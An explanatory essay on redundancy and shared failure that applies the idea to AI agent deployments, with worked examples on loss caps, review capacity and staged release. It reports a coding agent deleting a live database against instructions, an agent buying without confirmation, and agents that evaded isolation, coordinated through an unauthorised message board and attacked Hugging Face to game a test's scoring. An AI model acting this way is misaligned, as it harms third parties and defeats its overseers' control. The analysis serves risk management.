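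Slack is spare capacity, time, stock or cash. *Reliability and Maintenance Analysis of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* recommends giving a drone one oversized engine and running it gently, rather than adding a second engine with supporting equipment that can also break. Slack can absorb shocks that nobody foresaw, since the same spare cash can pay for a flood repair or a lawsuit. But even when nothing goes wrong, the drone carries a heavier engine on every flight, and an airline that leaves an extra hour between flights earns nothing from its aircraft during that hour.

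### When spare capacity pays

Taleb argues in *Antifragile* that redundancy can be an aggressive investment as well as a form of insurance. A company with spare fertiliser is safe if deliveries stop, and can sell the surplus at a large premium during a shortage.

Suppose a farm keeps spare fertiliser that cost $400 a tonne, and storage and interest come to $40 a tonne each year. If a shortage raises the price to $900 once in ten years, the profit of $500 a tonne averages $50 a year, which is $10 more than the cost of holding the stock. If shortages come once in twenty years, the profit averages $25 a year, and the farm loses an average of $15 a tonne each year. The stock may still be worth keeping as insurance.

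If the shortage stops the farm's own deliveries, it has to spread the spare fertiliser on its own fields, which saves the harvest but leaves nothing to sell. The high price also depends on other farms having run out. If they all kept spare stock, the price would rise less.

Spare cash is easier to turn into a gain because its owner can spend it on almost anything. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes the investor Warren Buffett, who told shareholders in 2009 that his company, Berkshire Hathaway, always keeps a lot of money around. In September 2008, during the financial crisis, Berkshire was able to invest $5 billion in the bank Goldman Sachs, a deal that Buffett said would have been impossible a week earlier or later. He added that Berkshire had also sold something it would normally have kept, so it faced a hard choice even with a large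 reserve.

Other redundancy is only insurance. *Adding Redundancy to Parry Risk* (Smith, 2015) quotes Taleb's remark in *The Black Swan* that "Mother Nature likes redundancies". A second kidney can keep someone alive after the first one fails, but the failure does not leave that person better off. The owner of a spare resource can gain from a shock only if the shock makes the resource more valuable and the owner can do without it.

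### Three checkers

Redundancy provides much less insurance when the backups share a weakness. Suppose three people check a company's invoices, and each misses 10 per cent of the errors. If they miss errors independently, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that a fifth of each person's misses come from one shared cause, such as a training manual that tells all three to accept a type of invoice they should reject. That cause hides 2 per cent of all faults from everyone. Each checker still misses 10 per cent in total, so each must miss 0.08/0.98 of the remaining faults, or about 8.2 per cent. The chance that all three miss a fault is then

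0.02 + 0.98 × (0.08/0.98)³ ≈ 0.0205,

or about 2.05 per cent. Out of 1,000 faults, about 20 get past all three checkers, compared with one if they were independent.

| Number of checkers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

A fourth checker would barely help here, because no number of checkers can bring the combined miss rate below 2 per cent. Correcting most of the errors in the manual would help far more. If the shared cause accounted for a twentieth of each person's misses instead of a fifth, three checkers would together miss about 0.59 per cent.

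In a common-cause failure, a single fault disables several supposedly separate components together. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* gives the example of a clinic that adds a second physicist to check treatment plans, but both physicists are so short of time that they miss the same critical item.

### Aircraft engines and hydraulics

Aviation regulators rely on this kind of multiplication. Downer reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires safety-critical parts of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so laboratories cannot test for this directly. Engineers instead measure how often each component fails and multiply the probabilities. If two independent components each have a one in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, the chance that both fail is one in 100 million.

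On 24 June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. The engines restarted after the plane descended out of the ash. The industry had thought the loss of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and fragments cut all three of the hydraulic systems the pilots needed to steer. On a Lockheed L-1011, the same maintenance staff had worked on all three engines and refitted their oil lines without the seals that prevent leaks.

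*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) separates failures that one component induces in another from failures with a common external cause. The distinction matters for prevention. Stronger casings or more widely spaced hydraulic lines might have saved the DC-10's controls but would not have kept ash out of the 747's engines.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software does not wear out, so a second copy of a program gives no protection against a mistake in the code. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a voting system accepts the majority's answer. The expected gain in reliability depended on the programs failing independently.

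John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1984 and published their full results in a 1986 journal article, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two American universities to write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

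The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst gave correct results in more than 99 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Roughly half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can disagree in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer also forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so attending the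 same university does not explain them. Some parts of the problem may have been harder for everyone. The acceptance tests may also have removed more of the faults unique to one program than of the shared ones.

Redundancy would still have helped a great deal. According to the published counts, the average version failed about 702 times in a million tests. If a voting system used three versions picked at random, two or more of them would fail together in about 37 of those tests, which makes voting at least 19 times as reliable as the average version. If the versions had failed independently, this would have happened in only about one test, so anyone who assumed independence would have overestimated the system's reliability more than thirtyfold.

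These figures may slightly understate the benefit of voting. Each test required 241 results, and Knight and Leveson counted a version as failing if any result was wrong. Two versions could therefore fail the same test through different errors, which a voting system comparing the results one by one might have corrected. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson did not claim that N-version programming never works, and they said their result might not extend to other programs. After supporters of the method attacked the study, Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it.

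Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the reliability life-critical software needs, because joint failures would be too rare to count. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again because language models write programs so cheaply, but the lower cost does not by itself make the versions fail independently.

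### How added safeguards can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra safeguards can reduce safety in three ways.

An added component can bring down the whole system. Downer illustrates this with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is 2.8 per cent. With four, it is 3.9 per cent, because the greater risk of an explosion outweighs the smaller risk of losing every engine. Boeing used a similar analysis, with far lower probabilities, to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines than with more.

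Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) recounts a case from Sagan's earlier work. The American air force kept a B-52 bomber circling over its missile-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that if the station stopped reporting, the crew could check whether it still existed. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed about seven miles away. If it had hit the radar, commanders might have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack.

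People may also take less care when they know that others are checking the same thing, which Sagan calls "social shirking". In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Don Norman suspects that this contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft without noticing that its switches were upside down. But the reviewers could have been diligent and still missed the fault if they all relied on the same incorrect drawings.

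Finally, a backup can encourage people to run a system closer to its limits. Two rubber O-rings sealed a joint in the space shuttle Challenger's booster rocket, the second as a backup to the first. On the night before the launch in January 1986, four managers at the booster's manufacturer wanted to wait for warmer weather. According to Sagan, they changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold stiffened both rings, hot gas escaped, and the shuttle broke apart. Other accounts emphasise pressure to launch on schedule, or NASA's habit of accepting risks that nobody had proved unacceptable. Sagan's explanation is compatible with both, since managers under pressure would welcome a reason to trust the backup.

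### Measuring the effects

All three effects are plausible, but whether another safeguard is worth adding depends on their size. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much Sagan's conclusion about shirking depends on his assumptions. In Sagan's model, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force is most effective with two guards, at 84 per cent, and is useless with six. If each additional guard instead multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85, five guards together are about 92 per cent effective. With a multiplier of 0.95, they are 99 per cent effective.

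No public data showed which version was right. Bunn added that each guard might be more effective in a larger force, because some guards at American plants had said they would run from an attack they had no hope of defeating. He proposed using mock attacks to measure how well guard forces of different sizes perform.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three mechanisms separately. Hiring more guards reduced security when it also let in more infiltrators than managers could control. Shirking alone only wasted effort, and riskier operation alone did not make the policy backfire. But the simulation assumed that shirking could never cut a guard's effectiveness below 55 per cent, so it could hardly have reproduced the collapse in Sagan's model, and it cannot replace the tests that Bunn wanted.

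Diversity among redundant parts reduces the risk that one cause will disable them all. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across oceans must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine, which makes a repeat of the L-1011's missing seals less likely. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* similarly argues for combining cameras, radar and laser sensors in a car, because glare that blinds one camera will also blind a second. Downer reports that diverse designs have proved safer than identical ones in experiments, though less safe than they would be if their failures were independent. A 20-pound swan will still strain engines of different designs if they were all built to withstand 4-pound birds.

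Testing also helps against shirking and overconfidence. If a manager plants known faults among the invoices, the manager can see which ones each checker misses, and nobody can rely on a colleague to catch them. Testing both O-rings together in freezing conditions could have shown Challenger's managers that the backup had the same weakness as the first ring. These tests need to be independent of the people whose work they measure. Bunn made that point about guards, who are unlikely to look hard for evidence of their own shirking.

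### From robustness to gain

*Redundancy and Robustness, Or, When is Redundancy Redundant?* (Kanno and Ben-Haim, 2016) defines a structure's redundancy as the amount of damage it can suffer without losing specified functions, and gives general conditions under which a strong form of redundancy is equivalent to robustness against uncertainty. Brooker (2019) lists more practical conditions for redundancy to help in a working computer system. The added complexity must not cause more failures than the redundancy prevents, and the system must be able to run with some parts missing, tell healthy parts from faulty ones and later return to full redundancy. An aircraft accident in January 1989 shows what can happen when healthy and faulty parts are confused. One of the two engines on a British Midland Boeing 737 failed, the pilots shut down the healthy one by mistake, and the aircraft crashed near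 Kegworth in England.

A system that meets all these conditions is robust to the loss of a part, but it doesn't necessarily gain from the loss. When the hotel's program recovers, the receptionist puts the diary away and the hotel is back where it started. The hotel could gain by selling or redeploying slack, or by using the failure to improve. But it can improve this way only if somebody notices the failure, and a good backup makes that less likely. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out that when a second barrier prevents an accident, people rarely notice that the first one failed, so it can keep deteriorating.

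All three invoice checkers could improve by reviewing their disagreements. With the faulty manual, they would disagree about roughly 220 of every 1,000 faults, and each disagreement would show that at least one checker had missed a fault. This review would not reveal the 20 or so faults that all three missed, most of them because of the manual. Those would stay hidden until a planted fault exposed them or a customer complained.

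## Where deployments of AI agents are fragile

Suppose the company with the three invoice checkers replaces them with an AI agent that reads each invoice, matches it to an order and pays it. The agent is faster, but it creates new risks for the company. Small errors can build up over a long task, and some payments cannot be recalled. The staff who supervise the agent can review only a limited number of its decisions. Copies of the agent tend to make the same mistakes, and the supplier may withdraw the underlying model.

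### Errors that build up over many steps

An agent that gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time has a 0.99ⁿ chance of completing n steps, assuming that errors at different steps are independent and that any uncorrected error spoils the result. That chance is about 90 per cent for ten steps, but about 37 per cent for a hundred.

Starting the whole hundred-step task again after a failure would raise the chance of success to 60 per cent, at the cost of 63 per cent more work on average. Checkpoints do much better. If a check after every ten steps catches any error and lets the agent redo those ten steps once, each block of ten fails twice in a row with probability 0.0956², or about 0.9 per cent. The chance of completing all ten blocks is then

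(1 − 0.0956²)¹⁰ ≈ 0.91,

and the agent does only about 10 per cent more work.

This calculation assumes that the checks are perfect and that a second attempt is independent of the first. If each check missed a fifth of the faulty blocks, success would drop from 91 to 76 per cent. If half of the faulty blocks failed for a reason that would recur on every attempt, such as a misread instruction, no number of retries could raise success above 61 per cent.

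A long chain of steps is unreliable, but by Taleb's local test it is not fragile to variation in its error rate. Over 100 steps, a steady error rate of 1 per cent per step gives a success rate of 37 per cent. If half the tasks had no errors and the other half had an error rate of 2 per cent per step, the average success rate would be 57 per cent. Variation helps because the typical task was already likely to fail, just as it helped the cup that an average blow would have broken. Whether compounding errors make a deployment fragile depends on how much harm a failed task does and whether anyone notices the failure.

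Real agents also vary from one attempt to the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs of each task. There were 165 general tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer service tasks. The paper's consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three runs out of five.

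Consistency was low for every model. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, improved only slightly over 24 months of new models. The gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible on the general tasks. Most models still performed well when the researchers made a fifth of tool calls fail, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. The researchers tested only two sets of tasks, each on a single software setup, so other agents may behave differently.

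Inconsistency is a serious problem for an agent that works unattended, but it makes retries more useful. An agent that always succeeds at the same 60 of 100 tasks gains nothing by retrying the other 40. If it instead had a 60 per cent chance at every task, retrying each failure once would raise its total from 60 to 84 on average. Retries help only if failures can be detected, and an agent's own confidence may not be enough to detect them. On the general tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found no noticeable improvement in how well confidence separated successes from failures. A checkpoint for the invoice agent should therefore use outside evidence, such as whether the payment matches the purchase order.

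### Teams of agents

Another way to catch errors is to have agents check one another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks, in 260 configurations. All had the same tools, prompts and overall computing budget. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In centralised teams, one agent divided up the work and checked the results.

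| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Discussion among equals | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Coordinator plus discussion | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The amplification figures estimate, from records of the agents' work, how much extra computation coordination failures caused. The figure for independent teams was 17, but they failed only about 1.2 times as many tasks as single agents (63 per cent against 53 per cent). Error amplification did not significantly predict success once Kim, Gu and colleagues allowed for other features of the teams, such as efficiency.

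Central coordination thus contained errors better than independent work by either measure, but on average it did no better than a single agent and took nearly four times as many rounds of reasoning. Results also varied widely between tasks. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions, centralised teams scored 81 per cent higher than single agents. On a planning task where each step depended on the previous one, centralised teams scored 50 per cent lower and independent teams 70 per cent lower. On command-line tasks, centralised teams did 19 per cent worse than a single agent, while independent teams did slightly better.

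The independent teams were also a weak form of redundancy, because nobody compared their answers or took a vote. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether several agents with a voting system would beat a single agent. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the success rates are out of date, but the researchers found similar preferences between arrangements when they tried newer models.

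A coordinator can catch a worker's mistake, but its own mistakes may reach every worker. If the coordinator in the invoice example misunderstood the company's payment policy, it would pass the misunderstanding on with each assignment.

### Actions that nobody can undo

A checkpoint lets an agent redo its work only if the work can be undone. Rabanser and colleagues cite two actions that could not easily be undone. A coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In their customer-service tests, the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were mild or moderate. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

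They leave these violations out of the overall reliability score because an average would hide them. An agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time may still cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent. The number of failures is a poor measure of risk when one failure can do more harm than all the others combined, which is the fat-tail problem again.

The company could make some irreversible actions reversible with modest inconvenience, for example by holding each payment for 24 hours and keeping deleted files for a month. These delays reduce the harm from any error that somebody notices in time. They do not help if the company discovers a misdirected payment only when the real supplier complains six weeks later, and no delay can retrieve customer records once an outsider has copied them.

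A loss cap limits the damage from an error even when nobody notices it. Suppose a fault makes the invoice agent send payments to the wrong account from six in the evening, at a rate of 40 an hour and $250 each. By six the next morning it has lost $120,000. If the payment system stops the agent after it has sent $5,000 in a day to accounts it has not paid before, the loss stops at $5,000, after half an hour. The company loses no more than that however long the fault lasts, just as someone who buys an option can lose no more than its price. The drawback is that on busy days the cap also blocks legitimate payments until a person approves them.

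Where the cap applies matters as much as its size. A limit of $100 per payment would let through a thousand wrong payments of $90, for a loss of $90,000. A daily limit for each agent is safer, but if the company runs twenty agents on the same model, a misleading invoice format could push all twenty to their $5,000 limits on the same day. The company therefore needs a limit on their combined losses too. The payment system should enforce it, since an agent may misread or ignore an instruction, as the Replit assistant did.

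Even a well-placed cap limits only losses that someone can count in advance. A dollar limit on payments does not stop an agent from deleting a database or sending a customer an insulting email. To prevent that kind of harm, the deployer has to restrict what the agent may do.

### More actions than people can review

Human approval can prevent an irreversible mistake, but people can approve only so much. In a hypothetical claims office, each action an agent takes earns $5, and staff can review 100 actions an hour. Any action beyond that number goes through unreviewed and costs an expected $50 in errors. For n actions in an hour, the result in dollars is

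f(n) = 5n − 50 × max(0, n − 100).

The office earns $400 from 80 actions and $500 from 100. With 120 actions it earns $600 but expects to lose $1,000 on the 20 that nobody reviewed, for a net loss of $400. The detection heuristic compares the average of the two outer results with the middle one:

(400 − 400) / 2 − 500 = −500.

An office with a steady load of 100 makes $500 an hour, while one whose load alternates between 80 and 120 makes nothing on average. Both have the same average load, so a manager who looked only at that figure would miss the difference.

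The office has two simple remedies. It could accept an average of 80 actions an hour, so that a swing of 20 in either direction stays within what staff can review. It would then average $400 an hour whether or not the load varied. Or it could hold the surplus from a busy hour until the next quiet one. Staff could then review all 200 actions over two hours, and the office would earn the full $1,000. A queue is better if customers don't mind waiting, but it works only while the average load stays within capacity.

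The size of the effect depends heavily on the $50 expected cost of an unreviewed action. If that cost were $2, the office would still earn $560 from 120 actions, and variation would reduce its earnings by only $20 an hour on average. Whether a shortage of reviewers makes a deployment fragile therefore depends on how much harm the unreviewed actions do.

Evidence from one company suggests that the harm may be small for ordinary software changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software firm whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The firm counted pull requests, or proposed code changes. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled.

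As a result, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Together these figures imply that the number of changes no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

If those changes had been as harmful as the ones in the claims office, the firm would be expected to have undone many more of them. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures did not worsen sharply even though the firm had far exceeded its capacity for human review.

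The firm may have escaped the losses in the hypothetical example because it had automated reviewers to take over part of the work, and because a developer can usually reverse a bad change to code, unlike a payment to a fraudster. The setting was also favourable, with many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools.

But He and colleagues used measures that could miss security incidents, faults that nobody traced to their source, and code that will be hard to maintain. They interpret the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality and say they cannot rule out other harms. The figures would also have stayed steady for ten months if the main danger were one rare and very damaging fault, just as John's salary stayed steady for ten years and gave no sign of the risk to his bank.

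### Models that share mistakes

The firm's automated reviewers are useful only if they catch errors that the AI writing the code misses. This is less likely under model monoculture, where many users or agents rely on the same model or on models with similar faults.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 per cent on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, the figures would have been 13 and 33 per cent.

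Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on the first. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A deployer who picks the two best models on the market may therefore get less variety than expected, even if different companies made them.

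Suppose a company has two models read every invoice and calls in a person when they disagree. If both are wrong on the same 5 per cent of invoices and give the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases, 3 per cent of all invoices go through with an error that nobody notices. If they gave the same wrong answer in only a third of those cases, 1.7 per cent would go through that way. The 5 per cent is invented. The leaderboard figures show only how often models agree when both are wrong, so the company would have to measure on its own invoices how often both are wrong.

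Random guessing is also a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two people who both got a question wrong would also agree more often than chance. If a question's official answer is wrong, two good models that give the same correct answer will both be marked wrong, which might explain part of the similarity among the more accurate models.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, two human reviewers 3.4 per cent, and a human and an AI 5.1 per cent. Some of the extra overlap may be harmless, since both reviewers may have spotted the same real flaw. Still, the figures suggest that a company with two human checkers could replace one with an AI and keep nearly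 all the variety in their judgements, but would lose much of it by replacing both with AIs.

Using one model to grade another has a similar weakness. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it made the same mistake. The effect tended to be larger for models from the same company as the judge.

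Monoculture may harm people who did not choose the model. In a simulation by the same researchers, up to 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 per cent of applicants received no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the firms had ranked applicants independently. All the firms were filling the same job, so many of those applicants may have been unsuitable. But an applicant whom one model mistakenly ranked too low would have had a poor chance at the other firms too, and no single firm would have seen anything wrong.

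### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test OpenAI was running on them. OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to its staff and records. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their findings appeared in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

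OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but according to METR, roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the investigation that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the test's scoring system worked, so that they could trick it.

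The incident shows how a deployment can depend on its agents being separate when they are not. A risk assessment that treated the 1,200 agents as independent would have multiplied small probabilities together, as the designers of aircraft with several engines did. Once the agents could communicate, a method that one found was available to the others within hours. Most of the agents also ran on the same internal model, and a second model accounted for about 5 per cent of the activity. Agents with the same model and similar tasks had similar reasons to join in, although the investigation did not test whether a mixture of models would have behaved differently.

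Hugging Face suffered the break-in, although it had not deployed the agents or set their permissions. A cap on OpenAI's own losses would not have protected Hugging Face. Limits on what an agent can reach, such as a block on outside networks, would protect other organisations as well as the deployer, as long as the agent cannot get around them.

The investigation was too narrow to establish which safeguard would have prevented the attack. It covered only the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, and did not assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the breach. In a separate presentation, OpenAI said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. The deployment was also unusual because it used highly persistent agents for hacking tasks. An agent that answers questions about refunds has fewer skills to misuse and, if its deployer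 is careful, far fewer permissions.

### A supplier that withdraws its model

An agent can also stop working because its model becomes unavailable. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from a more powerful model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

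According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same weaknesses. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported the next day that Fable 5 was available worldwide again.

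For the first time, a government's intervention had suspended general access to a model, and most customers probably had no reason to expect it. No technical fault was involved, so a deployer who judged the supplier by its record of such faults would have had no warning.

However, the order was too mild a supply shock to count as a black swan. Fable 5 had been on general release for only three days, so few deployers could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models kept working, so a customer who had just switched an agent to Fable 5 could have switched it back that evening. The same order would have done far more damage if it had applied to a model that customers had used for a year.

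When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had also added safeguards that sent some cybersecurity queries to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some users complained that routine coding work had become more restricted. A deployer who had tested an agent on Fable 5 in early June would have needed to test it again in July, because the system had changed under the same name.

A second supplier reduces the harm from such a gap. For example, an insurer's agent might handle 1,000 claims a day, while its staff can handle only 200 without it. If the model becomes unavailable for 19 days, as Fable 5 did, 15,200 claims pile up. If the agent can process 200 extra claims a day once the model returns, the insurer needs 76 days to clear the backlog. If a substitute model handles 700 claims a day during the gap and staff handle another 200, the backlog is 1,900 claims, which takes ten days to clear.

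The insurer has to prepare the substitute beforehand by connecting it to the same tools and testing it on real claims. Instructions written for one model may not suit another, because many models are very sensitive to wording. The insurer also has to keep this setup up to date, though it may never need it. For an agent that drafts internal memos, this would probably cost more than it saves.

How different the second supplier needs to be depends on the shock. Another Anthropic model was enough in June, but would not have been in February, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and the Defense Department and its partners could no longer use any of the company's products. An order covering all American developers would disable both suppliers if both were American. Such an order is plausible, since the government also required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their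 wider release. Because accurate models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes, a second supplier protects much better against losing a model than against its errors.

### What staged release can catch

A deployer can limit several of these exposures by introducing an agent gradually. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a closed trial into real use, and stricter ones for agents that act without human approval. The invoice agent might start with 1 per cent of the invoices and take on more as its record grows.

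Staged release works well for faults that occur often. If the agent mishandles one bill in 50, a trial of 1,000 bills will reveal about 20 errors. But if it does something disastrous once in 10,000 bills, the same trial has less than a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. A company that then processed 100,000 bills a month would expect ten disasters a month. Staged release is therefore a good defence against compounding errors and faulty updates, but the company still needs loss caps and tight permissions for the rare, irreversible actions that a trial is likely to miss.

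Introducing agents gradually can also show the load at which reviewers start to miss more errors. The claims office could measure its own response curve, instead of assuming one, by raising the load from 80 actions an hour to 90 and then 100 and planting known errors at each level to see how many its reviewers catch. If they begin to miss more at 90, the real limit is lower than the 100 the office planned for.

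A deployer that moves to a new model in stages still has most of its work on the old model if the new one becomes unavailable. If a customer had moved a tenth of its agents to Fable 5 by 12 June, only those agents would have been disrupted.

The trial itself also needs limits. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so withholding their release would not have prevented the harm. A trial on 1 per cent of a company's invoices is safe only if the agent cannot reach the rest of the company's money.

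## Whether AI systems can improve through failure

Suppose that during its trial the invoice agent pays a bill from a fraudster who has copied a supplier's letterhead. The company loses some money but learns of a kind of fraud it had not considered. Whether this reduces later losses depends on who uses the knowledge: the agent, the developer of its model or the wider industry.

The bill-paying agent could write itself a note about copied letterheads and read it before the next payment. *Position* (Jin and Lee, 2025), which urges AI researchers to take an antifragile approach to safety, discusses a similar technique called reflection. In reflection, an agent reviews a finished attempt and uses the review to guide the next one. The underlying model stays the same, so the lesson is lost if someone deletes the note, and other copies of the agent benefit only if they can read it.

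The developer could add the fraudulent bill, and variations on it, to the training data for its next model. Every customer might then benefit, but perhaps only months later, and the new training could make the model worse at something else.

The industry could learn from a shared report. Jin and Lee propose an AI version of CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of known software flaws. Someone who found a flaw would report it privately to the affected developer, allow a short time for repairs and then publish it, ideally with a fix. Banks and armed forces often cannot publish details, so they could exchange sanitised descriptions within trusted groups. The defrauded company has little reason to file a report, because its rivals would learn from the fraud without sharing the loss. Jin and Lee suggest bug bounties, recognition and regulatory credits as incentives.

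### The case against one-time tests

Jin and Lee object to treating safety as something a developer can establish once, before release. Conditions change after the test. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, often appear within days of an update to those safeguards. Even if conditions stayed the same, the tests would miss dangers the testers did not know about. A certificate of robustness can then make matters worse by encouraging people to trust the system too much.

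They also argue that a system nobody challenges can lose its ability to cope with the unfamiliar. A deployed model whose parameters stay fixed does not weaken from lack of exercise, so the comparison with an unused muscle is misleading. The model can become outdated as the world changes, or lose abilities when its developer retrains it for a narrow task, but these problems have different remedies.

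Jin and Lee propose making controlled exposure to rare events a standard practice during deployment, along with monitoring for new attacks. Most of the exposure would happen in isolated test networks or in "digital twins", detailed simulations of a particular real system. For example, the company could send its invoice agent a few fake bills every week through a copy of the payment system that moves no money. When a live test is necessary, Jin and Lee recommend starting with a few users or a non-critical task, getting users' consent and having a fallback ready. They want such tests to supplement ordinary safeguards, not replace them.

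### Measuring the cost of a mistaken model

Jin and Lee describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated decisions. At each step the system is in some state, and the agent chooses an action, which brings a reward and sets the probabilities of the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value V is the average total reward the agent earns by following it.

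Let M be the real environment and M† the agent's mistaken model of it, which distorts the rewards, the probabilities or both. Let π* be the best policy in M, and let π† be the policy that looks best in M†. The robustness gap is

Δ = V_M(π*) − V_M(π†).

Both values come from the real environment, so Δ measures what the mistake actually costs.

Suppose an agent operates a machine for two days, after which the company will scrap it. Each day the agent can run the machine for a profit of $100 or rest it. If it runs the machine on the first day, there is a 1 per cent chance of a breakdown overnight, which would cost the company $100,000 on the second day. The best policy is to rest the machine first and run it on the second day, for a profit of $100. Running it on both days gives an average of

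100 + 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100,000 = −$801.

If a breakdown costs only $5,000 in the agent's model, running the machine on both days appears to be worth $149, so the agent chooses that policy. The robustness gap is then $100 − (−$801) = $901.

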